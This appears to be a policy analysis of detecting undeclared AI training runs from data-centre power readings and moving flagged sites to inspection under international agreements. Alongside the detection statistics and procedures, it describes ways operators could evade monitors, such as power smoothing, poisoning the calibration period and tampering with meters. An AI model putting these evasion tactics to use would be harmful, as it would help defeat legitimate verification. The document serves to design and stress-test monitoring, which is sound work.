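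Some of these loads are probably common. A group of servers that only reads prompts may show a regular cycle when busy, as may servers running a large batch of tests on a finished model. Power controllers are also a known source. On a single A100, the researchers measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle was in the same range, so the frequency alone does not identify the cause. In a large cluster, though, the controllers of different chips should drift out of step. With 10,000 chips, a synchronised training signal would be 10,000 times as large as with one chip, while the controllers' combined signal would be only about 100 times as large.

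Backup power equipment can oscillate too. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted two hours and that Dominion traced to a data centre's backup supplies. This is far above the search band, but a meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would wrongly record it as 0.7 to 0.8 Hz. A faster meter would prevent this false alarm.

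Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies at which their own instruments are known to produce signals, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a similar list for each data centre. Monitors would need access to the site to draw up the list, and would have to update it when the operator changed the hardware, and perhaps when it changed the software.

### Power smoothing

Grid companies and data-centre operators want to get rid of the swings that the detector relies on. The utility Southern Company limits them to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured in steps of 0.1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates the main component of the swing at about 25 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, so a cluster would reach the limit at roughly 40,000. A cluster that complied could still have a swing of several megawatts, which a meter should easily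 detect.

Some methods go much further than such limits require. On a large training cluster, Ardestani and colleagues used software that completely removed the training pulses and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. The path-tracking program would presumably have little left to follow there. Other methods leave more of the signal. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (Zhu, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports that coordinating separate jobs cut the mean-square fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 74 per cent in numerical tests. This roughly halves the size of the swings, and the simulated detector still worked well with a signal half as strong.

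Batteries and similar storage can also smooth the load. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, built a 10-kilowatt prototype that smooths the power of a single rack without changing the training software. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they propose putting a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still varies. The meter could also go on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, monitors would need many more meters. Moving the meter would not help against smoothing by software, which makes the chips' own power use steady.

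A data centre may have a flat power curve simply because its operator smooths demand to protect the grid, so monitors could not treat a flat curve as proof that no training was taking place. If they treated smoothed sites as the IDC treats events with insufficient data, they might have to keep many of the largest data centres under review.

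## Setting alarm thresholds that analysts can keep up with

Each meter produces 288 five-minute windows a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per window would mean about three false alarms a day per meter, and monitors would have many meters. A worked example shows how many alarms analysts would face. Only its two detection figures come from research, which used simulated power readings.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
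|---|---|---|
| Sites with a meter | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Sites hiding a training run | 5, and later 1 | Assumed |
| False alarms | 1% of innocent windows | Simulation |
| Detection | 96% of training windows | Simulation, with extreme drift but no disguise |
| Review time per analyst | 1,320 hours a year | Assumed: 220 days of 6 hours |

The number of sites is at least plausible, since Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

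Each innocent site raises about 2.9 false alarms a day, so the 995 of them raise about 2,870 (2,880 if all 1,000 were innocent). The five violating sites add some 1,380 genuine alarms. One alarm in three is therefore genuine, which may seem tolerable, but the picture is much worse when monitors count sites. If false alarms are independent, the chance that an innocent site gets through a day without one is

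0.99²⁸⁸ = 0.055.

About 940 of the 995 innocent sites trigger at least one alarm each day, so a list of flagged sites includes nearly every site.

### Adding up evidence over a run

A training run lasts for weeks, so monitors don't have to decide after five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues tested a way to add up the evidence from successive windows:

1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 innocent windows, and calculate p = (1 + number of innocent windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001.
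2. Turn p into a factor, e = 1 ÷ (2√p).
3. Multiply together the factors of all windows so far, and flag the site when the product passes 1,000.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains products of this kind as winnings in a betting game. The monitor starts with one dollar and bets in each window that the site is not innocent. If half the innocent windows score at least as high as the new one, the bet multiplies the monitor's money by 0.71. If only one in 100 does, the bet multiplies it by 5, and if none of the 5,000 does, by 35.

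At an innocent site, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the monitor cannot expect to profit from the bets. The monitor might still turn one dollar into 1,000 by luck, but the chance of ever doing so is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. This result is Ville's inequality, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight" in practice, so monitors should expect a false alarm rate near the limit.

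In the simulations, the method flagged three of 2,000 innocent sites in a day, or 0.15 per cent. With so few false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent. The method would flag an obvious training run in ten minutes, because two windows that outscore all 5,000 innocent ones give a product of about 1,250.

Adding up evidence over time also helps detect disguised training runs. In the hardest case that Kimpson and colleagues tried, the operator varied the amount of work in each training step, and up to 73 per cent of individual windows escaped detection. The accumulated test still flagged 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent after a day. Longer monitoring would probably never have caught most of the others, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow on average.

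Under permanent monitoring, a long innocent period delays later detection. The one-in-1,000 limit applies to a single unbroken count, and at an innocent site the product typically shrinks by nearly a fifth with every window. After an innocent month, it is so close to zero that even an undisguised training run would need more than a day and a half to raise it to 1,000, and a disguised run could take far longer.

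Monitors could start a new count every day, but each count would have its own one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, so the network would flag about one innocent site a day instead of one in total. They could reduce this to one a year by raising the threshold from 1,000 to 365,000. A blatant run would still reach the higher threshold in 20 minutes, because four top-scoring windows are enough, so the change would mostly delay the detection of disguised runs.

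A simpler rule does surprisingly well. In tests on a single chip, Kimpson started an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold. With five-minute windows and independent errors, the chance that a given window starts a false alarm this way is

0.01 × 6 × 0.01² × 0.99² ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶,

where 6 is the number of ways to choose two of the previous four windows. That gives about 1.7 false alarms a day across the 995 innocent sites. Unlike the accumulated test, it takes no account of how far a window is above or below the threshold. Research on computer security has reached a similar idea. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules about how long to wait.

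### How many flagged sites are violating

Suppose monitors start a new count each day, and all the hidden runs are undisguised. The two methods then compare as follows.

| Method | Innocent sites flagged in a day | Share of flagged sites in violation, with 5 violators | With 1 violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm during the day | About 940 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Accumulated evidence | About 1 | 83% | 50% |

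With accumulated evidence, a flag is a good reason to investigate even when only one site in 1,000 is cheating. If the false alarm rate were 0.44 per cent, the top of the range from the simulations, the shares of flags that point to real cheating would fall to 53 and 19 per cent. Analysts could still work through that list. Graham and Le Bras report that analysts at the test ban's data centre reject about 43 per cent of the automatic events they review.

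Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector of rare events. The example is consistent with this. If disguise lowered the detection rate from 100 to 87 per cent, the share of flagged sites in violation would fall only from 83 to 81 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 98 per cent. The detection rate still matters because it determines how many violators are missed.

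### Innocent sites that look like training every day

All these figures assume that false alarms at an innocent site are random and average out over time. But an innocent site with a regular power cycle, like the non-training loads in the simulations, would raise an alarm in nearly every window, and adding up the evidence would only get it flagged sooner.

If 20 of the 995 innocent sites have such a cycle, perhaps because they process prompts in large, regular batches, the accumulated test flags all 20, along with the five violators and about one other innocent site flagged by chance. The share of flagged sites that are in violation drops from 83 per cent to 19 per cent, or to about 5 per cent if there is only one violator. The test flags the same 20 sites again the next day. Raising the threshold doesn't remove them, because the evidence against them grows as fast as it does for a real training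 run. Kimpson and colleagues mention a milder form of the problem, in which a background load that persists for weeks makes a site's false alarms cluster.

Monitors therefore need a register of known innocent sources. The test-ban treaty provides for one covering large chemical explosions. According to *Confidence-Building Measures*, an American commentary on the treaty's protocol, states report the place, time, size and purpose of any single blast of 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible. They also give yearly information on the sites and frequency of other large blasts. All of this is voluntary. The United States wanted it to be mandatory, but many other states feared the burden and doubted the benefit.

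Radioactive xenon is a closer parallel, because innocent sources release it constantly. According to the conference abstract *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* (2017), plants that make medical isotopes release so much that the treaty's stations detect civilian xenon every day. The project it describes measures the releases at the chimney and sends the data to the people who monitor for explosions. A journal article also titled *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* (2023) reports on monitors at two isotope plants.

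In *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*, Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues then used the project's data to predict which xenon isotopes each treaty station would detect. They also checked the releases against the IDC's screening limits. Releases from an isotope plant occasionally exceeded the limit for one isotope ratio, but never for another. An analyst without the chimney data might mistake those releases for signs of an explosion.

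An AI register could list the frequency, size, cause and usual timing of each site's innocent cycles. Monitors could then compare each reading with its entry, so that a swing of 20 megawatts would still raise an alarm if the registered cycle were only 2 megawatts. The register should not switch off alarms at the listed frequencies, because Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knows the list could move a training run's cadence into a listed band.

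### Calibrating on a site's own readings

Data centres differ, so monitors would probably set each site's threshold from readings taken there while no undeclared training is supposed to be running. The operator could raise the threshold by training during this calibration. Suppose the threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the calibration windows exceed. If the operator trains during 5 per cent of the windows, those windows can make up the whole top 5 per cent, and the threshold rises to the scores that training produces.

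In Kimpson's experiments on a single chip, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work used for calibration reduced detection of the best-hidden run from 100 per cent to zero. Each window lasted five seconds, so the added training totalled a minute and a half. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so testing it with an undisguised run would not have revealed the problem. A stricter threshold is easier to corrupt in this way. At 1 per cent, about 15 minutes of training in each day of calibration could be enough.

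The accumulated test should be less fragile against ordinary training. If 1 per cent of the calibration windows contain training, a later training window that outscores all the innocent ones still has a p-value of at most about 0.01. Each such window multiplies the product by at least five, so the product would pass 1,000 within five windows.

### When two tests must agree

A second kind of evidence, such as network traffic or cooling-water temperature, could cut false alarms sharply. How much it helps depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. Suppose each test flags 1 per cent of innocent sites in a day and 90 per cent of violators.

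| Rule | Innocent sites flagged | Violators flagged (of 5) | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Both must flag, errors independent | 0.1 | 4.1 | 98% |
| Both must flag, errors identical | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Either may flag, errors independent | 20 | 5.0 | 20% |

If the errors are independent, requiring agreement removes 99 of every 100 false alarms and misses about half a violator more. If they have the same cause, it removes none. A regular batch of prompts, for example, can produce a rhythm in both the power draw and the network traffic. Partial overlap does a lot of damage too. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both tests flag an innocent site is

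0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0031,

which gives three false flags a day instead of one every ten days.

Two analyses of readings from the same power meter are the least useful pair, because a faulty meter or a battery that smooths the load affects both. Total energy use would add little anyway, because Kimpson and colleagues found that it only weakly limits hidden computation.

The accumulated test can combine sensors without requiring each to pass its own threshold. *E-values* (2019) combines independent evidence by multiplication. When nobody knows how the sources depend on each other, *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) states that essentially no rule that treats them equally does better than the plain average. If the power evidence is 500 and the network evidence is 40, their product is 20,000, far above the threshold of 1,000, but their average is 270. An average never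 exceeds the larger number, so unless monitors can show that the sensors fail for different reasons, combining two sensors cannot bring a site over the threshold when neither sensor does so alone.

A monitoring body might also want several sensors as backups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes layers of verification that could each do the whole job, so that an agreement survives the failure of one. Using sensors this way favours the "either may flag" rule, which misses the fewest violators but produces the most false alarms. Monitors could use that rule to choose sites for a quick check, and require the sensors' results to agree before doing anything expensive.

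### From alarms to analysts

Nobody knows how long an analyst looking for undeclared AI training runs would need for each case, but the IDC's workload provides a rough benchmark. The review unit that Qorbani and colleagues describe often needs two outside helpers for the fifth of the work that exceeds its capacity. At that rate, the whole job takes about ten people. With the working hours assumed above, ten people have a combined 36 hours a day to review about 145 automatic events, or about 15 minutes per event. The time per event is probably lower for recent years, when there were more events.

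A data-centre alarm could take ten minutes to investigate if the explanation is obvious, an hour if the analyst has to compare several records, and a day or more if the operator has to answer questions. The next table gives the number of analysts needed on a day when five hidden runs are under way and nobody has explained any of the flags.

| What analysts review | Cases a day | At 10 minutes | At 1 hour | At 8 hours |
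|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every five-minute alarm | 4,250 | 196 | 1,200 | 9,400 |
| Every site with an alarm that day | 945 | 44 | 260 | 2,100 |
| Sites flagged by accumulated evidence | 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 13 |
| The same, plus 20 sites that resemble training | 26 | 1.2 | 7 | 58 |

The threshold method affects the number of analysts needed more than the review time does. If alarms were based on accumulated evidence, a team about the size of the International Data Centre's could spend most of a day on every case. At that pace, the 20 look-alike sites would overwhelm the team. But if a good register let analysts check each of those sites against its entry in ten minutes, the number of analysts needed would fall from 58 to 14.

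Analysts should also treat a continuing alarm as one case. Kimpson reports both how often an alarm starts and how much of the time it is on. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the alarm started only four times but was on almost continuously.

Sensors on individual chips would need much stricter thresholds than a meter for the whole site. Kimpson's single-chip monitor has one false alarm every 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

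These averages leave out surges. A software update that made many inference servers run in a regular cycle could trigger alarms at hundreds of sites at once, much as a large earthquake gives the IDC a surge of aftershocks to process. Analysts would need some spare capacity, or permission to let less urgent cases wait.

### Sites that raise no alarm

A site may raise no alarm because it is innocent or because the meter can't detect a violation there, so AI monitors would need a category like the IDC's "insufficient data". Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sites smooth their power so well that no rhythm reaches the meter. If all five violators are among them, the accumulated test flags one innocent site a day and no violators, yet its statistics look excellent. Monitors should count those 100 sites as unchecked and examine them in some other way. The accumulated test can skip a missing window by giving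 it a factor of 1, but monitors should still record the gap, because an operator could interrupt the meter whenever a training run was active.

To measure how many violations the meters miss, inspectors would have to examine some sites that no test has flagged. The IDC does something similar with its bulletins. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2017) describe "spot checks" in *Assessing the consistency, quality, and completeness of the Reviewed Event Bulleting*, in which experienced analysts recheck selected data without tight time limits. These checks take a great deal of staff time. *Continuous assessing of the Reviewed Event Bulletin with waveform cross correlation* calls them the final, independent level of review and says their targets include missing large events and "bogus" ones.

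In a larger check in September 2024, the IDC compared three days of its Reviewed Event Bulletin with a baseline bulletin it produced independently several weeks later. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, by Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, reports the results against a target of 98 per cent.

| Events in the baseline | Number | Also in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 4 and above | 63 | 61 (96.8%) |
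| Magnitude 3.5 and above | 169 | 156 (92.3%) |
| All | 238 | 215 (90.3%) |

The bulletin missed its target in every row, though one more match would have been enough for the larger events. Saragiotis and colleagues consider the comparison meaningful only above some magnitude, because tiny events are so numerous. Still, the result shows that trained analysts who review everything miss some events.

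Random audits of data centres would measure the system's overall performance better than they would catch individual cheats. Suppose inspectors visit 50 of the unflagged sites each month and always recognise a violation. A site that trains secretly for three months then has a 14 per cent chance of a visit. If a full year of 600 visits finds nothing, the share of violators could still be as high as

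1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.5 per cent

at 95 per cent confidence. That is five sites in 1,000, the number the example began with.

The workload will also grow, as it has at the IDC, when better sensors and lower detection thresholds bring in smaller sites. The middle of Pilz and Heim's range for the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 20,000. With a meter at each, the accumulated test would flag about 20 innocent sites a day, which would occupy 44 analysts if each site took eight hours to check. Monitors could return to one false alarm a day by raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 20,000, and a blatant training run would still pass it in 15 minutes. But if 2 per cent of the new sites also resembled training, no threshold would remove those 400 sites.

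## What analysts would check, and how a case would move to inspection

A flag from a power meter means only that a site's electricity use looks like training. Analysts would have to compare the flag with other records before anyone sent inspectors, and no monitoring body has a procedure for this yet. The design below combines published proposals, and most of its parts come from two papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is a RAND working paper led by Mauricio Baker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty with a commentary. The order of the checks and the rules for closing a case are illustrative.

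### Reviewing one flagged site

Suppose the meters flag a data centre with 20,000 H100s, which the operator says are all serving a chatbot. The analysts begin with the checks they can do quickly and without the operator's help.

| Check | Record it leaves | What would close the case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Meter log, seal numbers, camera footage | Nothing; the site needs new readings |
| Known innocent source | Register entry and the measured difference | Frequency, size and timing all match |
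| Declared workload | The sample of work repeated, and the results | The declared work explains the whole signal |
| Chip inventory | Dated list of chips and their connections | The links are too slow for a large run |
| Permits and images | Dated documents and photographs | Nothing; they can only support or contradict other records |
| Operator's explanation | Question, answer and the time of each | A repeat under observation gives the same signal |
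| Second analyst | Signed decision, with any disagreement | Agreement that an earlier check explains the flag |

A meter can fail, or someone can tamper with it. The RAND paper suggests packaging that reveals tampering, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. If the meter was faulty, nobody knows what the chips were doing, so analysts should keep the case open until they have new readings. A match with the register of innocent sources is more reassuring, but an operator could fake one, so analysts should put a random sample of the matching cases through the remaining checks too.

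Checking the declared workload is probably the most informative step. A program picks a random sample of the declared work, repeats it on computers that both sides trust, and compares the outputs. Small differences are normal because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the operator declared something other than AI, the method depends on the task. Anyone can quickly verify the results of cryptocurrency mining, for example, but a scientific simulation may need its own method.

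To repeat the work, the analysts need the chatbot's prompts, which users may not want anyone to keep. The RAND paper suggests storing them for perhaps a few days, so once a run is flagged, the operator would have to be required to keep the relevant records until the case ends. The operator might also alter the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries data into or out of the data centre. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check that they still match the hashes. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

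MIRI's draft treaty requires each government to submit a register of its chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP between two updates, so the 14 days' notice the draft requires before anyone moves chips may be more useful. The register also lists the connections between chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, limits on these connections are harder to evade than other simple measures, though better methods of distributed training could weaken them.

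Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that hardware reports also cover memory, networking and cooling, but rates this as hard to introduce while no international body can demand it. Krawec also describes how the IAEA checks states' reports against what its inspectors collect and against outside information. Analysts could similarly check hardware reports against permits and satellite images. For instance, new cooling units at a site whose chip count hasn't changed would need an explanation.

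The analysts question the operator only after these checks, because questioning would alert an operator who is cheating. If the operator attributes the rhythm to a large batch of prompts, the analysts can ask to have the same batch run again while the meter is running. If the same rhythm returns, they close the case and add the source to the register.

A second analyst then reads the records before seeing the first analyst's conclusion. They close the case if an independently checked record explains the whole signal. If the data are missing or inconclusive, they hold the case and set a date for the next review. They pass the case on if the declared work can't explain the signal or the operator refuses to answer.

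### Who can start an inspection

The RAND paper describes several responses to ambiguous findings, each more burdensome than the last. Monitors can first request clarification, then investigate one site or activity more intensively, with more samples and interviews. Next, they can ask that people, starting with the operator's own employees, be allowed to read information that normally only a program may read. In extreme cases, they can demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour per H100, the price the paper assumes elsewhere, a pause at the 20,000-chip site would cost nearly $1 million a day. Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a state gains less from a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to prove.

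Under MIRI's draft treaty, any party may request an inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The suspected country must then give access within 24 hours, and both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

A proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which grew out of a research sprint at Uppsala in April 2026, is meant to avoid this problem. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, as well as sites with anomalies and sites that a government asked about. Certain anomalies would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state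 had to accuse another. They argue that governments have tended not to request such inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some support to this argument. It lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever demanded one, according to Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. States may have held back for other reasons, such as a preference for settling suspicions privately.

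False alarms are the main problem with automatic triggers. In the earlier example, the accumulated test flags about one innocent site a day among 1,000. If half the sites were in one country, that country would face some 180 unnecessary inspections a year, while MIRI's draft allows 20. Sites whose ordinary work regularly resembles training would add many more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. Triggering an inspection only after the second analyst had passed a case on would cause far fewer inspections, but the process would no longer be fully automatic, and governments could put pressure on the analysts.

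States can use secret intelligence, which a trigger cannot, and they face the political consequences of an accusation. But their judgement isn't reliable either, as the American suspicions about the Kara Sea event showed. Scher mentions another possibility, an international judge who approves searches and whom the host country has agreed to in advance.

A compromise might be to start the inspection once the review is complete, unless a majority of states votes to stop it. The test-ban treaty already applies this rule to inspections under way. A suspect's allies would then need a majority to block an inspection, which a single Council member can do under MIRI's draft by withholding consent.

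### Finishing before the training run does

Daley argues that an agreement needs checks during training and a fast way to challenge a suspicious run. In the timetable below, the 48 hours for an answer come from the test-ban treaty and the 24 hours for access come from MIRI. The other times are assumptions.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Meters accumulate enough evidence for a flag | 1 |
| Analysts check records without the operator | 1 |
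| Operator answers | 2 |
| Second analyst reviews the case | 1 |
| Decision to inspect | 1 |
| Inspectors gain access | 1 |
| Inspectors establish what the chips are doing | 3 |
| Total | 10 |

Whether ten days is fast enough depends on the number of chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the 20,000 H100s in the example would need

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

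or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days, and with 400,000 only about a week. Above roughly 290,000 chips, the developer finishes before the inspectors do. The chip inventory therefore gives each case its deadline, and analysts should take the largest sites first, even if smaller ones have stronger signals.

At the very largest sites, this kind of review would be too slow. Monitors would need either the power to order a pause as soon as meter readings looked suspicious, or inspectors who were already there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, usually two per plant. Placing two at each of 1,000 data centres would take 2,000 inspectors, about 20 times as many as the chemical weapons organisation employs, but a few dozen could cover the very largest sites.

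### Monitoring that reveals too much

Daley's central argument is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A monitor who wants to know whether a training run stayed below a limit may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Daley draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because of this conflict between transparency and security.

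Even summaries can expose secrets. A rival might use a series of simple compliance reports to work out how often a company starts new experiments. It could combine them with satellite images and information on hiring and purchases to work out when the company's next model is due. It can also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and its opponents will then demand more access.

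Daley's answer is a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored country must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore unrelated information would not be enough.

As Daley says, it remains conjecture that this can be done for large AI clusters against a hostile government. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but not across a whole monitoring system. No rule for the official channel can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

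Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before, which is somewhat reassuring. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and the two countries told each other where their nuclear bases were. But code or a trained model taken from a data centre could be useful to a competitor immediately, whereas knowing where a missile is doesn't help anyone build one.

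### Why governments could not simply share the readings

Test-ban monitoring avoids most of this conflict. A seismometer mainly records how the ground moves, so member states can share all the raw data, as the Lop Nor dispute showed. Raw readings from a data centre would be far more sensitive. At two readings a second, a meter produces 172,800 numbers a day, and a rival could use them to learn about the site's work schedule and equipment. A daily report of only "flagged" or "not flagged" would reveal much less, but it would give other governments no data to check.

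The most promising solution is to move the analysis to the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Each government could examine the analysis program in advance and perhaps submit its own tests. The readings would stay inside the centre, and only a short result would leave it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, combine such a centre with special-purpose hardware at the monitored sites. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but a few years of serious effort might make it possible.

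Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. The UN board doubts that it would withstand every state's attempts to break in. Even with Google's cooperation, a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had practical limits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), some proprietary code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and checked the report that was supposed to prove the system was genuine. The estimated computing overhead was under 5 per cent, and the main expense was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

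Proposals differ on who should see the results. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China everything the monitoring body receives, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own verdict. This is close to the test ban's openness, at least for two countries, but the opposite of what Daley recommends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that on-site inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. That would protect trade secrets well, but inspectors following up a flag would need to see more.

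### Where a remote alert fits

The RAND paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check a whole agreement by itself:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that read the traffic between chips
3. sensors such as power meters, combined with repeats of the declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

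A power alert alone is not one of these layers. The paper lists classifying work by its power use among 15 supplementary methods, because the information is too coarse to complete any verification task. Satellite images, financial audits and inspections for hidden clusters are on the same list. Monitors can therefore use an alert to decide where to apply stronger methods, but it is weak grounds for accusing anyone. It also cannot reveal undeclared sites, which have no meter. The paper warns that a cheat will choose whichever route the monitors cover worst, so more meters at known sites might add little if the search for hidden ones remained poor.

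Whistleblowers could help with both. The paper counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent.

With 30 people it would be only 26 per cent. A government could keep a secret project small and choose loyal staff, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know. To protect whistleblowers, the paper suggests that employees regularly visit a building the monitors control. Every visit would last equally long, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. MIRI's draft adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

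A tip and an alert are most useful together. The tip can give analysts a reason to reopen a closed case, and the old meter readings can help them judge whether the tip is true.

### What banks' suspicious reports achieve

Banks already run a large system of this kind. Software flags unusual transactions and staff investigate them. If the suspicion remains, American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Banks and other businesses filed more than 4.1 million of these reports in 2025, 8 per cent more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

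Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) explains that FinCEN used an industry figure of 42 per cent for the share of cases that lead to a report, which means more than half end without one. FinCEN estimated that evaluating 5.56 million cases took 1.8 million hours, or about 20 minutes each. These figures leave out the alerts that staff dismissed before opening a case.

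The time estimates are disputed. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* cites a survey in which banks spent 21.41 hours on each report they filed, while FinCEN's estimate is 1.98 hours. The trade groups want lighter rules, so they have a reason to prefer the high figure, but the gap suggests that an AI monitoring body could badly underestimate how many analysts it needs. In the earlier example, 26 cases a day at ten minutes each needed 1.2 analysts. If each case took about 11 times as long, which is the ratio between the two estimates, they would need 13.

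Banks must also report large cash transactions, whether suspicious or not. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 167 million such reports between 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The reporting threshold has not changed since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have avoided at least 90 per cent of the reports. A fixed FLOP threshold could likewise bring in more and more cases that analysts don't have time to read.

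The reports are still useful, though mostly not for starting investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the system, cites official figures in which suspicious activity reports started only 11.7 per cent of investigations by the US tax authority. Yet the authority's criminal investigators used bank filings in nearly every financial crime case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). Investigators seem to learn of most cases in other ways and then search the filings for evidence. AI monitors could likewise find records of closed cases useful in later investigations.

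But such an archive is also a target for spies. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found FinCEN had broken several data-protection rules. An AI-monitoring archive would contain the information that Daley wants to keep from rivals.

FinCEN also can't say how well its system works. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an audit that found FinCEN received little data from law enforcement agencies on how they used the reports. From the start, an AI monitoring body should record the final outcome of every case, including those it closed, so that it can tell useful tests from those that only create work.

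### Finding the staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest-paid of these engineers earn nearly four times as much as the highest-paid inspectors, and AI companies would want to hire many of the same people. The chemical weapons organisation also limits its staff to seven years, and already loses experienced inspectors as a result. An AI body with the same limit would lose people just as they had learned to recognise unusual cases.

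Checking meter seals, chip registers and satellite images, however, does not require leading AI engineers, and people who can do it are cheaper to hire. Judging whether declared code could have produced a particular signal is harder, but a small group of specialists could do that for all the cases that reach this stage. They would need frequent retraining to keep up with new methods. Former employees of AI companies would be the obvious recruits, but they might have to review their old employers.

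### AI assistance for analysts

The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day and already uses an AI model to rank them by likely relevance. As Krawec describes it, analysts then confirm or discard each item and correct its labels, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. An AI monitoring body could do the same with permits, company announcements and shipping records almost immediately. A ranking mistake would waste time or bury a useful document, but it would not close a case.

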